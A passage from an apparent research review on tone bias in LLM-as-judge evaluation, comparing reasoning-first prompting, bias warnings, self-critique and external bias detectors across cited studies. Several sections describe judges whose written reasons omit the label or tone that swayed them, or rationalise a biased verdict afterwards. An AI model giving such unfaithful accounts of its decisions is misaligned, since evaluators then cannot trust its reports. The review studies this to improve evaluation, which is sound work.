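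None of the four studies isolates this. Chun and Elkins removed the rules against personal stories but kept the thresholds. Their three ambiguous cases came closer to isolating it, with a drift of +2.3 points (−2.7 to +7.1). In one of these, the model had to decide whether a student had made "substantial progress", and the drift was +8.2 points (−1.5 to +17.9). This is consistent with the explanation, but the interval includes zero. A proper test would use the same loan file twice, once with the threshold and once with an instruction to use good judgment.

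When Saim and Jiang repeated their test on situations where most people share a view, the shifts were about as large, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on people disagreeing about the case. A widely shared norm left out of the prompt may not protect a judge from these shifts the way a stated rule does.

Another explanation is that models go easier on the person they are talking to. Li and colleagues come closest to isolating this, since the post was identical in both stages. However, only the first stage asked for an evaluation, so some of the leniency in the second could come from the missing request. The emotional notes appeared only in the second stage, so the study doesn't show whether they would also soften an evaluation written for someone else. In the acceptability ratings, the narrator's feelings mattered even though the model had an explicit rating task, so an effect doesn't require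 an emotional user.

Model size probably affects how strongly a model reacts when there is something to react to, but it explains less than it first seems to. In the acceptability ratings, the larger Llama model changed its order of claims in 7% of groups with a negative emotion and the smaller one in 20%, and Llama 3 8B stood out in the immigration cases. But the two Llamas in the ratings are also different releases, and OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the replies to users, the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, reacted less than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

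Some of the emotion may have carried relevant information. Chun and Elkins wrote stories with no bearing on the criteria, whereas "out of anger" can change what an action means. They also tried stories that hinted at relevant evidence and found a drift of +0.3 points, but the interval from −6.7 to +7.9 is too wide to support a firm conclusion. A note that someone has been lonely lately is partly relevant, since it is a good reason to phrase criticism gently but not to find the person blameless.

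Much of the grading that people want from language models falls between these tasks. Judging whether an essay's argument is convincing is more like judging "substantial progress" than checking a credit score, so the near-zero result for loans may not apply to essays.

### What "mood" can mean for a model

Ordinary use doesn't change a model's parameters. A judge that has just read a despairing essay takes nothing from it into the next prompt unless the software copies some text across. If a model has a mood in any useful sense, it lasts as long as the emotional text stays in the prompt. (Earlier essays in the same prompt are a separate problem, which isolated grading addresses.)

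It is less clear how the emotional text affects the verdict while it is present. Saim and Jiang suggest that models absorb associations from human writing, where people describe bad acts in angry or disgusted language and good ones in warm language. An emotional word would then pull the verdict towards the judgement that usually accompanies it. They also cite research that found information about sentiment in the internal layers of Llama models. This shows that the information is available when the model produces a verdict, but not that the verdict depends on it.

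Models could also have learned the social convention of going easy on someone who is upset. If this convention has a stronger effect than association, sadness near a questionable act would soften the model's criticism instead of lowering the act's rating, as association would.

Negative emotions in the narrator's account generally made ratings harsher, while a note that the user was lonely or distressed made replies more lenient. A model's reaction therefore seems to depend on whose emotion it is and whom the model is addressing. A general gloomy mood, like that of the people interviewed on rainy days, should have made the verdict harsher in both cases. Neither study examined the models' internal workings to check this explanation.

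Even if a judge gives an essay a lower mark for its despairing tone, a despairing note from the student above the essay could still raise the mark. Evaluators therefore need to test the essay's tone and the accompanying note separately, and record whether each raises or lowers the mark.

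## Reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning before giving a verdict makes judges more robust to several biases other than tone bias, mainly on questions with a checkable answer. It is also an obvious remedy for tone bias, since people rely less on their feelings when they have time to think, but there is much less evidence about its effect on tone bias, and most of it is discouraging.

### Three ways to make a judge reason

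The easiest way to make a grader reason first is to ask for an explanation before the verdict. A prompt might read, "Compare the two answers for correctness. Explain your comparison in a few sentences, then write A, B or tie." This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

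A judge can also solve the task itself before it reads any answers. This takes two prompts:

1. "Which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11? Work it out step by step."
2. "Below are a question, a worked solution and an answer. Mark the answer correct if it agrees with the solution, and incorrect if it doesn't."

The software copies the solution from the first prompt's output into the second prompt. The answer's tone can't affect the solution, because the first prompt doesn't contain the answer. CALM, the bias benchmark by Ye and colleagues, has a weaker version with only one prompt. That prompt includes the instruction to "independently solve the user question step-by-step first", but it also contains the two answers, so they can still influence the solution.

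The third option is a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before replying. The prompt can then be very short, such as "Rate this answer's correctness from 1 to 10. Reply with the number only." The model writes its reasoning in a separate part of the output. Many recent models let users turn the reasoning on or off.

None of these prompts mentions tone. (Warning the judge about tone and having it review its first verdict are separate remedies.)

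### Judges that explain first still react to tone

CALM's standard prompt asks for a short explanation before the verdict. So the 2024 judge models that changed 20% to 35% of their verdicts when the tone changed had all been told to explain first.

Lukassen and colleagues used the same instruction in October 2026. For their five newer LLM judges, changing the tone still altered 29 to 38 more verdicts per 100 than repetition did. The typed decision models in the same study, which return probabilities and write no explanation, seem to be similarly affected. A typical one fell from 99% accuracy to 42% when the better answer became emotional, which means at least 28 of every 100 verdicts changed over the whole test. The two kinds of judge differ in other ways, but writing a short explanation doesn't seem to offer much protection.

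No comparable result exists for solving the task first. Ye and colleagues didn't combine their one-prompt version with the tone test. On ordinary pairs, it made most judges more accurate, by 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and 7% for GLM-4. They also cut the criteria down to correctness and helpfulness and told the judge to correct mistakes, so some of that gain may have come from those changes.

Lee and colleagues' work on hedging comes closest to a direct test. Reasoning before the verdict reduced Llama 3 70B's penalty for hedging in pairwise comparison but increased it in single-answer scoring.

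### Reasoning models and other biases

Two studies from 2025 tested judges that reason at length. Neither included tone among its biases, so both are only indirect evidence here.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models for four biases: majority opinion, fake authority, answer position and irrelevant remarks. They compared two reasoning models with close relatives that don't reason at length. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, and their relatives were DeepSeek-V3 and the original Llama. The fifth model was GPT-4o. The models compared answers from four preference datasets and answered ten-option questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology.

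The table shows how often a model kept its choice after a false claim that most people, or an authority, favoured a wrong answer. Each figure is a percentage averaged over four datasets.

| Misleading claim | Data | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama trained to reason | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Preference | 61 | 67 | 67 | 77 |
| Majority opinion | Factual | 76 | 61 | 81 | 88 |
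| Fake authority | Preference | 94 | 83 | 91 | 90 |
| Fake authority | Factual | 55 | 39 | 55 | 80 |

The reasoning model did better in only four of the eight comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions, which fits R1 but not the Llama model. (For majority opinion, each reasoning model has identical figures for history and psychology, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out history doesn't change which model in each pair does better.)

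Some of these changes are probably noise. On the mathematics questions, the Llama model trained to reason got 37% right both with and without the majority claim, but gave the same answer in both cases only 48% of the time. Without a consistency rate, it's unclear how many of its answers would have changed anyway.

Reasoning helped more clearly against irrelevant remarks, which are probably the closest of the four biases to emotional context. On one preference dataset, a remark about the better answer lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 70% to 40%, but R1's only from 68% to 56%. In the Llama pair, accuracy fell from 80% to 60% for the model without the extra training and from 78% to 74% for the model with it.

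Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran a cleaner comparison. They used the same Qwen 3 models with reasoning turned on and off, and kept the content of the prompt the same. For the bias tests, they took the version with 4 billion parameters and made six kinds of change:

- swapping the two answers
- claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them
- naming a supposed source, such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert"
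- giving the answer's author a demographic identity
- adding an irrelevant sentence
- padding the worse answer

On average, 85% of verdicts stayed the same after these changes when the model did not reason first, and 91% did when it reasoned first. The rate rose for all six changes, most of all for padding (from 74% to 83%).

The results differ widely between kinds of task, which the average doesn't show. The next table averages five of the six changes. It leaves out padding, which Jayarao and colleagues tested on only two of the four categories.

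| Category | Verdicts unchanged without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| Difficult chat | 80.2 | 85.0 |
| Safety | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and programming) | 83.2 | 96.1 |

The gain was 13 points where the judge could check the work and almost zero for ordinary chat, where there was little room for improvement. A small part of the gain could come from differences in how random the output was, because Jayarao and colleagues used the developer's recommended settings, which differ between the two modes.

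Even with this caveat, the study is good evidence that reasoning can make a judge less sensitive to irrelevant changes. It is weaker evidence about tone, because a judge can easily recognise "90% of people believe" as a claim to set aside, but tone is part of every sentence the judge has to read for content.

### JudgeBiasBench's claim about reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues tested tone, and they credit reasoning for the robustness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. But Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they don't name as a reasoning model, was less sensitive to tone than all three. So was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that writes no reasons.

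The claim isn't much stronger for the other biases. Averaged over all twelve biases, o4-mini's rate was 12.3% and Kimi's was 12.4%. When the answers swapped places, Kimi lost 25.4% of its correct verdicts, while the three reasoning models lost 8% to 10%. Kimi also did worse on majority opinion. But R1 was more sensitive than Kimi to seven of the twelve biases, including length, formatting and assertiveness.

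The reasoning models look better mostly because the other general-purpose judges in the benchmark were older or much smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo differs from R1 in its size, its training data and how its developer trained it on human preferences, and any of these could change how much tone affects its scores. Comparing different models therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

A same-model comparison could. It would go like this:

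1. Choose one model that can run with reasoning on or off, and use the same prompt and temperature in both modes.
2. Give it the same pairs of answers with emotional wording in the better answer, the worse answer, both and neither.
3. Repeat the neutral pairs to measure random variation in each mode.
4. Compare the excess and the signed measure s between the two modes.

If the excess fell from 0.30 without reasoning to 0.10 with it, reasoning would have prevented about two thirds of the changes caused by tone. Reasoning might instead raise accuracy but leave the excess at 0.30, in which case the judge would be better at the task but no less biased.

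Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for tone. It wouldn't be difficult, because CALM's tone prompts are public and many current models have both modes.

### Why written reasons can fail

A judge generates its reasoning and its verdict from the same prompt, including any emotional text in it. If angry wording makes an answer seem worse, it can also affect which of the answer's qualities the judge discusses. More reasoning then produces a longer justification for the same biased verdict.

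Ye and colleagues distinguish a bias's explicit influence, where the judge's reasons openly give weight to the irrelevant attribute, from its implicit influence, where the attribute affects the verdict but doesn't appear in the reasons.

In their example of the angry dictionary answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet explicitly gave the tone as a reason for switching. Counting the tone against the answer may have been a mistake, and a clearer rubric might fix it.

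Ye and colleagues' example of implicit influence involves an answer that GPT-4o had revised. As judge, GPT-4o gave the original answer 6 out of 10 and the revised one 7. When the prompt also showed the conversation in which the revision took place, the score rose to 8. The written reasons were similar each time and never mentioned the revision. They illustrate the distinction with individual cases and don't report how often tone bias is explicit or implicit.

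It can also be hard to tell the two apart. Ye and colleagues present one case of authority bias as explicit. After they added a fake web link to an answer about world poverty, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to that answer and praised it for "citing specific statistics from the World Bank". But the statistics had been there from the start, and the explanation doesn't mention the link. The model's first verdict had also praised the other answer for explaining why people misjudge poverty trends, while its second said the same discussion might not address the question as effectively.

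This looks like a judge finding reasons for a preference it already had. One case can't prove that, especially since GPT-3.5 Turbo changed about 9% of its verdicts on this kind of data even when nothing was edited. But the case does show that a judge can cite the same passage for or against an answer, depending on the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a similar finding by Wu and Aji, whose judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified this by praising the writing.

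A judge's written reasons can omit what influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) put labels on answers, such as "New". Both judges in the study chose answers marked "New" more often, and their written reasons often did not mention the label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses a similar method with labels for source, gender and race, and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the label whenever the verdict changes. An evaluator could test tone the same way, by counting how many explanations mention it when a paired rewrite changes the verdict.

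In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly biased reasoning correlates with biased answers. They gave five small open models questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, such as who is likely to have committed a crime when the text doesn't say. They then used Llama 3 70B to label each model's reasoning as biased or unbiased. The correlation was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias, so a biased answer could follow reasoning that looked fair.

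The study is about stereotypes rather than tone, and the models answered questions instead of grading. Rajwal and colleagues also counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes, which probably lowered the correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a fair-sounding explanation as proof of a fair verdict. Chain-of-thought prompting made some models fairer and others less fair.

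Written reasoning does affect a model's answers, though. When Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models generally gave fairer answers, and biased reasoning made them worse. This suggests that reasoning can help if it is kept free of bias. A solution written before the judge sees an emotional answer meets that condition, unlike an explanation written afterwards.

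Long reasoning can also go wrong partway through. In some of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning that Wang and colleagues read, the model began with an independent evaluation, reached the claim about majority opinion and then gradually adjusted its criteria to fit the majority. In another case, the remark "Answer A will go hiking this weekend" dominated the reasoning on a question about where a pear was, and the model chose the wrong answer. An emotional passage could plausibly have the same effect. Wang and colleagues also found that inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers made DeepSeek's models favour the later one. This happened with DeepSeek-V3 too, so the weakness may come from shared training data rather than from reasoning.

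### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

Having the judge solve the task first is most useful when its answer can determine the verdict. If the judge has already worked out that 0.9 is larger than 0.11, it only has to check whether "Regrettably, 0.9 is greater than 0.11" gives the same answer, and it can ignore the sentence's tone.

In Jayarao and colleagues' tests, graders were more accurate when they had something to compare the answers against. Without reasoning, Qwen 3 4B chose the better answer 77% of the time on mathematics and programming. Its accuracy rose to 86% with a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to 96% with its own reasoning turned on. Judging with reasoning took about two and a half times as much computation as judging without it.

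In the simple model from the section on emotional wording, d is the gap in quality that the judge perceives and t is the penalty for tone. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, a correct solution makes d larger, but there is no reason to expect it to change t. With t = 1, increasing d from 1 to 4 raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 95%. The judge is still biased, but the bias rarely decides the result.

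This doesn't work if both answers are correct, as they were supposed to be in CALM's tone pairs. The solution would show a tie on correctness, so the judge would still have to choose on style, where tone can influence it most. For such pairs, it is better to have the judge mark each answer for correctness and to allow ties.

The solution also has to be right. On the mathematics questions in the majority-opinion test, DeepSeek-R1 got 92% right before anyone tried to mislead it, and DeepSeek-V3 got 56%. A judge that relied on V3's solutions would often mark correct answers as wrong, whatever their tone. The judge's own accuracy on the task is therefore worth checking before using this method.

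Essays, condolence letters and advice usually have no single correct answer to compare against. A judge could write its own essay first, but it might then mark down a good essay for taking a different approach, which would replace one bias with another.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) suggests that reasoning makes less difference on moral questions. The study gave moral scenarios to five frontier models with reasoning on and off, but didn't test the effect of tone. Agreement between the models was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models most, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but this rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Reasoning made verdicts less dependent on demographic details in three of the five models, and more dependent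 in none.

When people can write down what they want, a detailed rubric may help a judge more than extra reasoning. On safety comparisons, Qwen 3 4B was right 84% of the time with the basic prompt, 88% with reasoning and 95% with a detailed rubric but no reasoning. The rubric described what a proper refusal contains and which faults to penalise. A rubric for essays could similarly define what counts as evidence and specify whether tone earns any marks, which would give the judge clearer criteria to reason about.

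It also helps to check how much a judge reasons. In the study of moral judgments, average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens per call for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5 (a token is a word or part of a word). Thirty-three tokens is a sentence or two, shorter than any of the judges' explanations that Ye and colleagues print as examples.

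## Warning the judge and reviewing its verdict

An evaluator can warn a judge about tone bias before it grades, or have the verdict checked for tone bias afterwards. On emotionally worded science questions, both methods usually raised the accuracy of three recent judges, but only by a few points. The right answer to those questions always sounded gloomy and the wrong ones cheerful, so a judge that merely started marking down cheerful answers would have improved too.

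### Three procedures

In the steps below, q is the question, R is the set of answers, b is a description of the bias and J is the judge.

**Bias-aware prompting** takes q, R and b, and returns a verdict v.

1. Write the usual judging prompt with q and R.
2. Add b and an instruction to ignore the bias.
3. Run the judge once: v = J(q, R, b).

**Self-debiasing** takes the same inputs and has the judge criticise its own verdict.

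1. Get a first verdict without a warning: v₁ = J(q, R).
2. Show the judge q, R, v₁ and b, and ask whether the bias affected the verdict. The output is a critique k that ends in "yes" or "no".
3. Show the judge the critique and ask for a final verdict: v₂ = J(q, R, v₁, k).

**An external bias detector** is a separate model, D, that replaces the critic. The inputs are q, R, descriptions of several biases, the judge's name and a maximum number of rounds, T.

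1. Get a first verdict: v = J(q, R).
2. Have D read the question, the answers and the verdict, and return a critique k with a "yes" or "no".
3. If D's label is "no", return v.
4. If it is "yes", show k to the judge, replace v with its new verdict and go back to step 2. After T rounds, return the latest v.

A warning needs one call to the judge, while self-debiasing needs three. None of these procedures removes the emotional wording, so the judge still reads it every time.

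### The sentiment questions

Yang, Bao and colleagues introduced the detector in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025). Yin, Wu and colleagues compared all three procedures on more recent models in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). Both teams tested emotional tone with the same 500 questions, which Yang and colleagues had adapted from ScienceQA, a set of science questions.

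These are multiple-choice science questions with three or four options. GPT-4o rewrote the right option in a negative tone, such as sad or frustrated, and the wrong ones in a positive tone. The judge had to pick the right option, so its task was more like answering exam questions than grading answers.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the bias with two answers about the capital of France. In the wrong answer, Madrid "proudly stands" as the capital, while in the right one, Paris "merely serves" as the capital, "offering little beyond its administrative role". The last phrase adds a false claim, so a judge looking for the most accurate option could object to it whatever its tone. This is only an illustration, and the real test questions may not have this problem.

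### Results for three recent judges

Yin and colleagues at the bank Capital One tested Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. The models ran at temperature 0 with their default reasoning. The table shows the percentage of sentiment questions they got right.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | External detector | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
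| gpt-oss-120b | 86.2 | 86.0 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 82.5 |

Self-debiasing helped each of the three judges get 16 to 18 more questions right out of 500. The warning helped Claude most, which got 22 more questions right, but gpt-oss-120b got one fewer.

The standard prompt already told the judge that its selection should be "objective and free from bias". The added warning defined sentiment bias as favouring pleasant or encouraging language over neutral or negative language, and told the judge to consider only factual correctness. Claude's improvement therefore shows that a specific warning can reduce bias that a general one leaves in place.

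Yin and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and for tone they don't report how many errors each method fixed and how many it introduced. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for Claude's improvement if self-debiasing fixed 17 errors and introduced none, but it would be hard to rule out if self-debiasing fixed 47 and introduced 30. They also didn't test the judges on these questions in neutral wording, so some of the gains may come from fixing ordinary science errors rather than tone bias.

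In a separate test of confidence, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote wrong answers to sound certain and right ones to sound hesitant. Claude got 99.0% right with the standard prompt, which left almost no errors to fix. For the other two judges, the warning and self-debiasing each removed about half of the errors, raising accuracy from around 92.5% to around 96%. However, some of the answers meant to sound hesitant may not have done so. The example in the paper begins "Nothing in particular happens", which contains no hedge.

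The warning raised accuracy most on authority bias, where the wrong answers cited fake sources. Gemma's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 74.8%, and Claude's from 78.8% to 90.6%. Hedging may have contributed to these gains too, since at least one of the right answers ended with "not totally sure though" and the warning told judges not to mark down an answer for sounding unsure.

### Where accuracy fell

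Yin and colleagues tested seven biases on three judges, which makes 21 combinations. Self-debiasing improved 20 of them. Their abstract says that warnings also brought "consistent improvements", but the warning improved only 13 combinations, left one unchanged and made seven worse:

- formatting, for all three judges
- answer length, for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma
- tone, for gpt-oss-120b
- answer position, for Claude

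These drops were small, between 0.2 and 1.8 points, and some are probably noise. Yin and colleagues reported self-debiasing results on Claude's position test in three places, with slightly different set-ups, and the results ranged from 91.2% to 92.6%.

The external detector did more damage. It lowered five of the nine results for authority, confidence and formatting, biases it had not been trained on. It also made all three judges less consistent when the answers swapped places, even though it had been trained on position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%, the largest drop in the study.

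### How the detector learned to find bias

Yang and colleagues built training sets for four biases: length, position, majority opinion and sentiment. They made the training examples in four steps:

1. Have a judge answer a question in its original form and in its biased form.
2. Label the second verdict "biased" if the judge was right the first time and wrong the second time. Label it "not biased" in every other case.
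3. Give a reasoning model the biased version, the judge's name, its verdict and the type of bias, and have it explain whether the verdict was biased.
4. Discard the explanation if its conclusion doesn't match the label.

This left about 1,670 explanations. Yang and colleagues used them to fine-tune four small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

A model that learned only from the yes-or-no labels did well on the ordinary test but scored zero on a new set in which the longer answer was always right, apparently because it had learned to treat the shorter answer as correct. The detector that learned from explanations did much better on the new set.

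The detector's task is also harder than the labels suggest, because each label depends on how the judge answered the original question, but in use the detector is given only the emotional version. The 14-billion-parameter model correctly labelled 82.8% of a test set in which half the verdicts were biased.

Most verdicts are not biased, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Tone misled the judges in about 15% of Yang and colleagues' sentiment examples, or 150 out of every 1,000. If the detector is right 82.8% of the time on both kinds of verdict, it will flag 124 of the 150 biased verdicts and 146 of the 850 unbiased ones. More than half of its flags would be false alarms, so the judge has to be able to reject a bad critique.

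### The detector's results on emotional tone

The next table shows how eight judges did on the sentiment questions with the 8-billion-parameter detector. The last column counts only questions the judge got right in neutral wording, so it comes closer to measuring the removal of tone bias. This assumes the detector reviewed only the emotional versions, as the procedure's description suggests.

| Judge | Alone (%) | With detector (%) | Gain (points) | Gain on questions right in neutral wording (points) |
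|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4 | 85.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.5 | 83.3 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.4 | 87.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69.5 | 83.0 | 13.5 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4 | 86.6 | 22.2 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.1 | 90.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 87.4 | 89.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The average gain was 8.5 points, of which 5.9 came from questions the judge got right when they were worded neutrally. The other 2.6 points, almost a third, came from questions it got wrong even with neutral wording, so they reflect the judge getting better at science rather than less tone bias.

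The detector's critique compares the options, which probably explains this. With the detector's help, the smallest Llama did better than GPT-4o with the same help. Some of the smaller judges may simply have adopted the detector's answer. GPT-4o also gained only 0.8 points when it saw the detector's yes-or-no label alone, compared with 2.8 points with the full critique.

Yang and colleagues also tried a plain warning on Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy on the sentiment questions fell from 86.1% to 85.6%, a difference of two or three questions. Lee and colleagues' warning about expressions of certainty had similarly little effect on an earlier 70B Llama. Claude Opus 4.6 responded much better, so a warning that works for one model may not work for another.

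The detector took about 1.5 seconds and 470 tokens per review on a high-end graphics processor. Yang and colleagues put the added cost at $2.38 per 1,000 verdicts with GPT-4o as the judge. Self-debiasing needs no training data or second model, but it calls the judge two extra times, and the judge may be much more expensive to run than a small detector.

### Recognising bias and correcting a verdict

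In CALM, Ye and colleagues tested whether GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognise biases. They showed each model a judging prompt that contained a bias, together with definitions of eight biases, and asked which were present. GPT-4-Turbo identified sentiment bias in 96% of cases and Claude in 72%. Claude never answered that there was no bias, so it must have chosen the wrong type in the remaining 28%.

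As judges, though, the same two models changed about a third of their verdicts in CALM's tone test.

The recognition test was easy, which helps explain this contrast. Under its definition of sentiment bias, the model had to look for obviously cheerful, sad, angry or fearful wording, so it could pass by noticing that an answer sounded angry. It didn't have to work out whether the anger had affected a verdict, and it never judged the answers again. To correct a verdict, a judge has to notice the wording, conclude that it made a difference, and choose differently.

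Yin and colleagues found a case that failed at the second of these stages. The question was what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The right answer was a hesitant statement that vaccines don't cause autism, but Claude chose one that cited the paper as evidence that they do. In its critique, Claude correctly identified the paper as fraudulent but still labelled the verdict unbiased, because the answer it had chosen seemed more relevant to the question.

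According to Yin and colleagues, this was the typical failure on authority bias. Of Claude's 106 errors, self-debiasing fixed 28 and the warning fixed 62. They think the warning does better because the judge can discount the citation before it forms a preference, and doesn't have to work out afterwards why it chose as it did. It may also have mattered that the critic was told to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased, since a biased choice nearly always has another possible explanation.

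The last stage can also fail because some judges keep their verdict after the detector has flagged it. Yang and colleagues found this especially in larger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Keeping a flagged verdict is sometimes right, since a detector can raise many false alarms. A worse problem was that GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were more likely than the other judges to be wrong when they kept a flagged verdict.

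### Overcorrection

A warned judge could plausibly overcorrect and start to favour gloomy answers over cheerful ones. The sentiment questions can't show whether this happens, because the gloomy option was always right, so a judge that always picked it would score 100%.

A hypothetical judge answers 100 questions whose right answer is gloomy and 100 whose right answer is cheerful, before and after a warning.

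| | Right answer gloomy | Right answer cheerful | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80 | 92 | 172 |
| After the warning | 90 | 82 | 172 |

The sentiment test contains only the first kind of question, so the warning appears to raise accuracy by 10 points, but accuracy over both kinds hasn't changed. On the signed measure from the measurement section, the advantage of a cheerful tone goes from +6 to −4, so the judge is now biased against cheerful answers, by slightly less than it used to favor them.

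In their warning to the judge, Yin and colleagues describe sentiment bias as a preference for positive language, although they later tell the judge to ignore negativity too. But the judges in CALM marked down cheerful answers as well as sad ones, and telling such a judge to be wary of pleasant language could strengthen its bias against cheerful answers.

Most of the other tests have the same limitation. The right answer was always the short one in the length test and the plain one in the formatting test, so overcorrection would have raised those scores. The small falls there must have another cause. The position test is the exception because it shows the judge both orders, so a new preference for the second answer would make the judge less consistent. The warning told judges to reconsider if they were leaning towards the first answer "by default". Claude then became slightly less consistent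 and the other two judges became more consistent, which is weak evidence of overcorrection at best.

A fair test of a tone warning would need equal numbers of gloomy and cheerful right answers, plus some pairs in which both answers have the same tone.

### Losing correct verdicts

A review can also change verdicts that were right. Let a be the judge's accuracy before the review, r the share of its wrong verdicts that the review fixes, and l the share of its correct verdicts that the review spoils. The change in accuracy is

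(1 − a)r − al

so the review does harm overall when l is greater than r(1 − a)/a. Claude Opus 4.6 started with an accuracy of 0.864 on the sentiment questions. If a review fixed a quarter of its errors, spoiling just 4% of its correct verdicts would cancel the benefit. The more accurate the judge, the smaller the share of correct verdicts it can afford to lose.

On authority bias, the warning spoiled about three of Claude's correct verdicts and self-debiasing spoiled none. The size of l is unknown for tone.

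The evidence of lost verdicts is clearer for other remedies. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies on five judges, in experiments run between April and June 2025. One was a plain baseline prompt. The other eight were a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, a reference answer, repeated votes, a panel of different models, a second run with the answers in reverse order, and two combinations of methods. The paper doesn't describe any of them as a warning about bias or a review of the judge's own verdict.

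On 400 pairs ranked by people, combining a rubric, reasoning and reversed order corrected 69 of Claude Sonnet 4's errors but made 23 of its correct verdicts wrong. For GPT-4o, the same method corrected 42 errors and introduced 39, a net gain of three correct verdicts.

Judging each pair again with the answers in reverse order gives a simple second opinion. If the two verdicts disagree, the result is a tie. On 200 pairs with one clearly better answer, this rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%, because a tie was always wrong. The rule is therefore much better suited to pairs whose answers are close in quality.

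An evaluator can measure both kinds of change by keeping the first and final verdicts and comparing them on a sample with known answers.

### Whether the nine-strategy comparison applies to tone

Soumik calls style bias the largest bias in the study, but uses the term only for a preference for text with headings, lists and other markdown formatting over plain prose with the same content. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

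Step-by-step reasoning reduced style bias most consistently, to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its style bias rose slightly, to 0.73.

These results don't carry over to emotional tone. Soumik didn't even test formal against casual wording. Formatting is also easier to separate from content than tone is, because software can remove headings and bullet points without changing any words.

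### Naming the bias in advance

Bias-aware prompting requires someone to guess which bias to warn about. In their tests, Yin and colleagues always warned the judge about the bias they had added, but an evaluator grading ordinary answers doesn't know which biases are present.

They tested how much naming the bias matters for self-debiasing, though only on Claude. One version of the critic's prompt asked about "any systematic bias", and another defined all seven biases without saying which one applied. Naming the bias made no real difference on the sentiment questions. Claude got 90.2% right with the first prompt, 89.8% with the second, and 89.8% when the prompt named sentiment bias.

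Naming the bias in the prompt mattered a lot for length. Self-debiasing raised Claude's accuracy from 94.0% to 98.6% when the prompt named the bias, but only to 94.8% with a general prompt about bias. Emotional wording may be easier to notice than length. An evaluator who wants to catch more than tone could list several biases in the prompt, which raised Claude's accuracy on length to 97.8%.

Each test still contained only one deliberately added bias. An angry answer that is also long and badly formatted would be harder to review, because the critic could attribute the bias to the wrong feature.

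### A critic with the same preferences

If a judge is biased against angry answers, the same model may be just as biased when it acts as the critic. It could then justify the verdict by citing clarity or relevance, much as Claude did in the Wakefield case.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether the critic would be more lenient on a verdict because it was the model's own. In one condition they told Claude that the verdict was its own, and in the other that it came from a different model. Accuracy after the review never differed by more than 0.8 points, and on the sentiment questions it was 90.0% and 89.8%. So Claude doesn't seem to favor its own verdicts. This doesn't show that the critic is free of the judge's tone preferences, because the same model wrote the critique in both conditions.

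In this study, all three judges gained more on the sentiment questions from their own critiques than from the outside detector's, although for Gemma the difference was only 0.2 points. But the detector is much smaller than the judges, so its independence may have helped while its weaker reasoning hurt.

Yin and colleagues argue that self-debiasing works because the model can already judge fairly and only needs a prompt to do so. They contrast this with the claim by Huang and colleagues (2024) that language models can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Yin and colleagues' explanation is convincing for science questions, where a judge that can identify the right answer can ignore the tone, but less so for essays, where tone may change how persuasive the writing seems. They say their results still need testing on subjective tasks.

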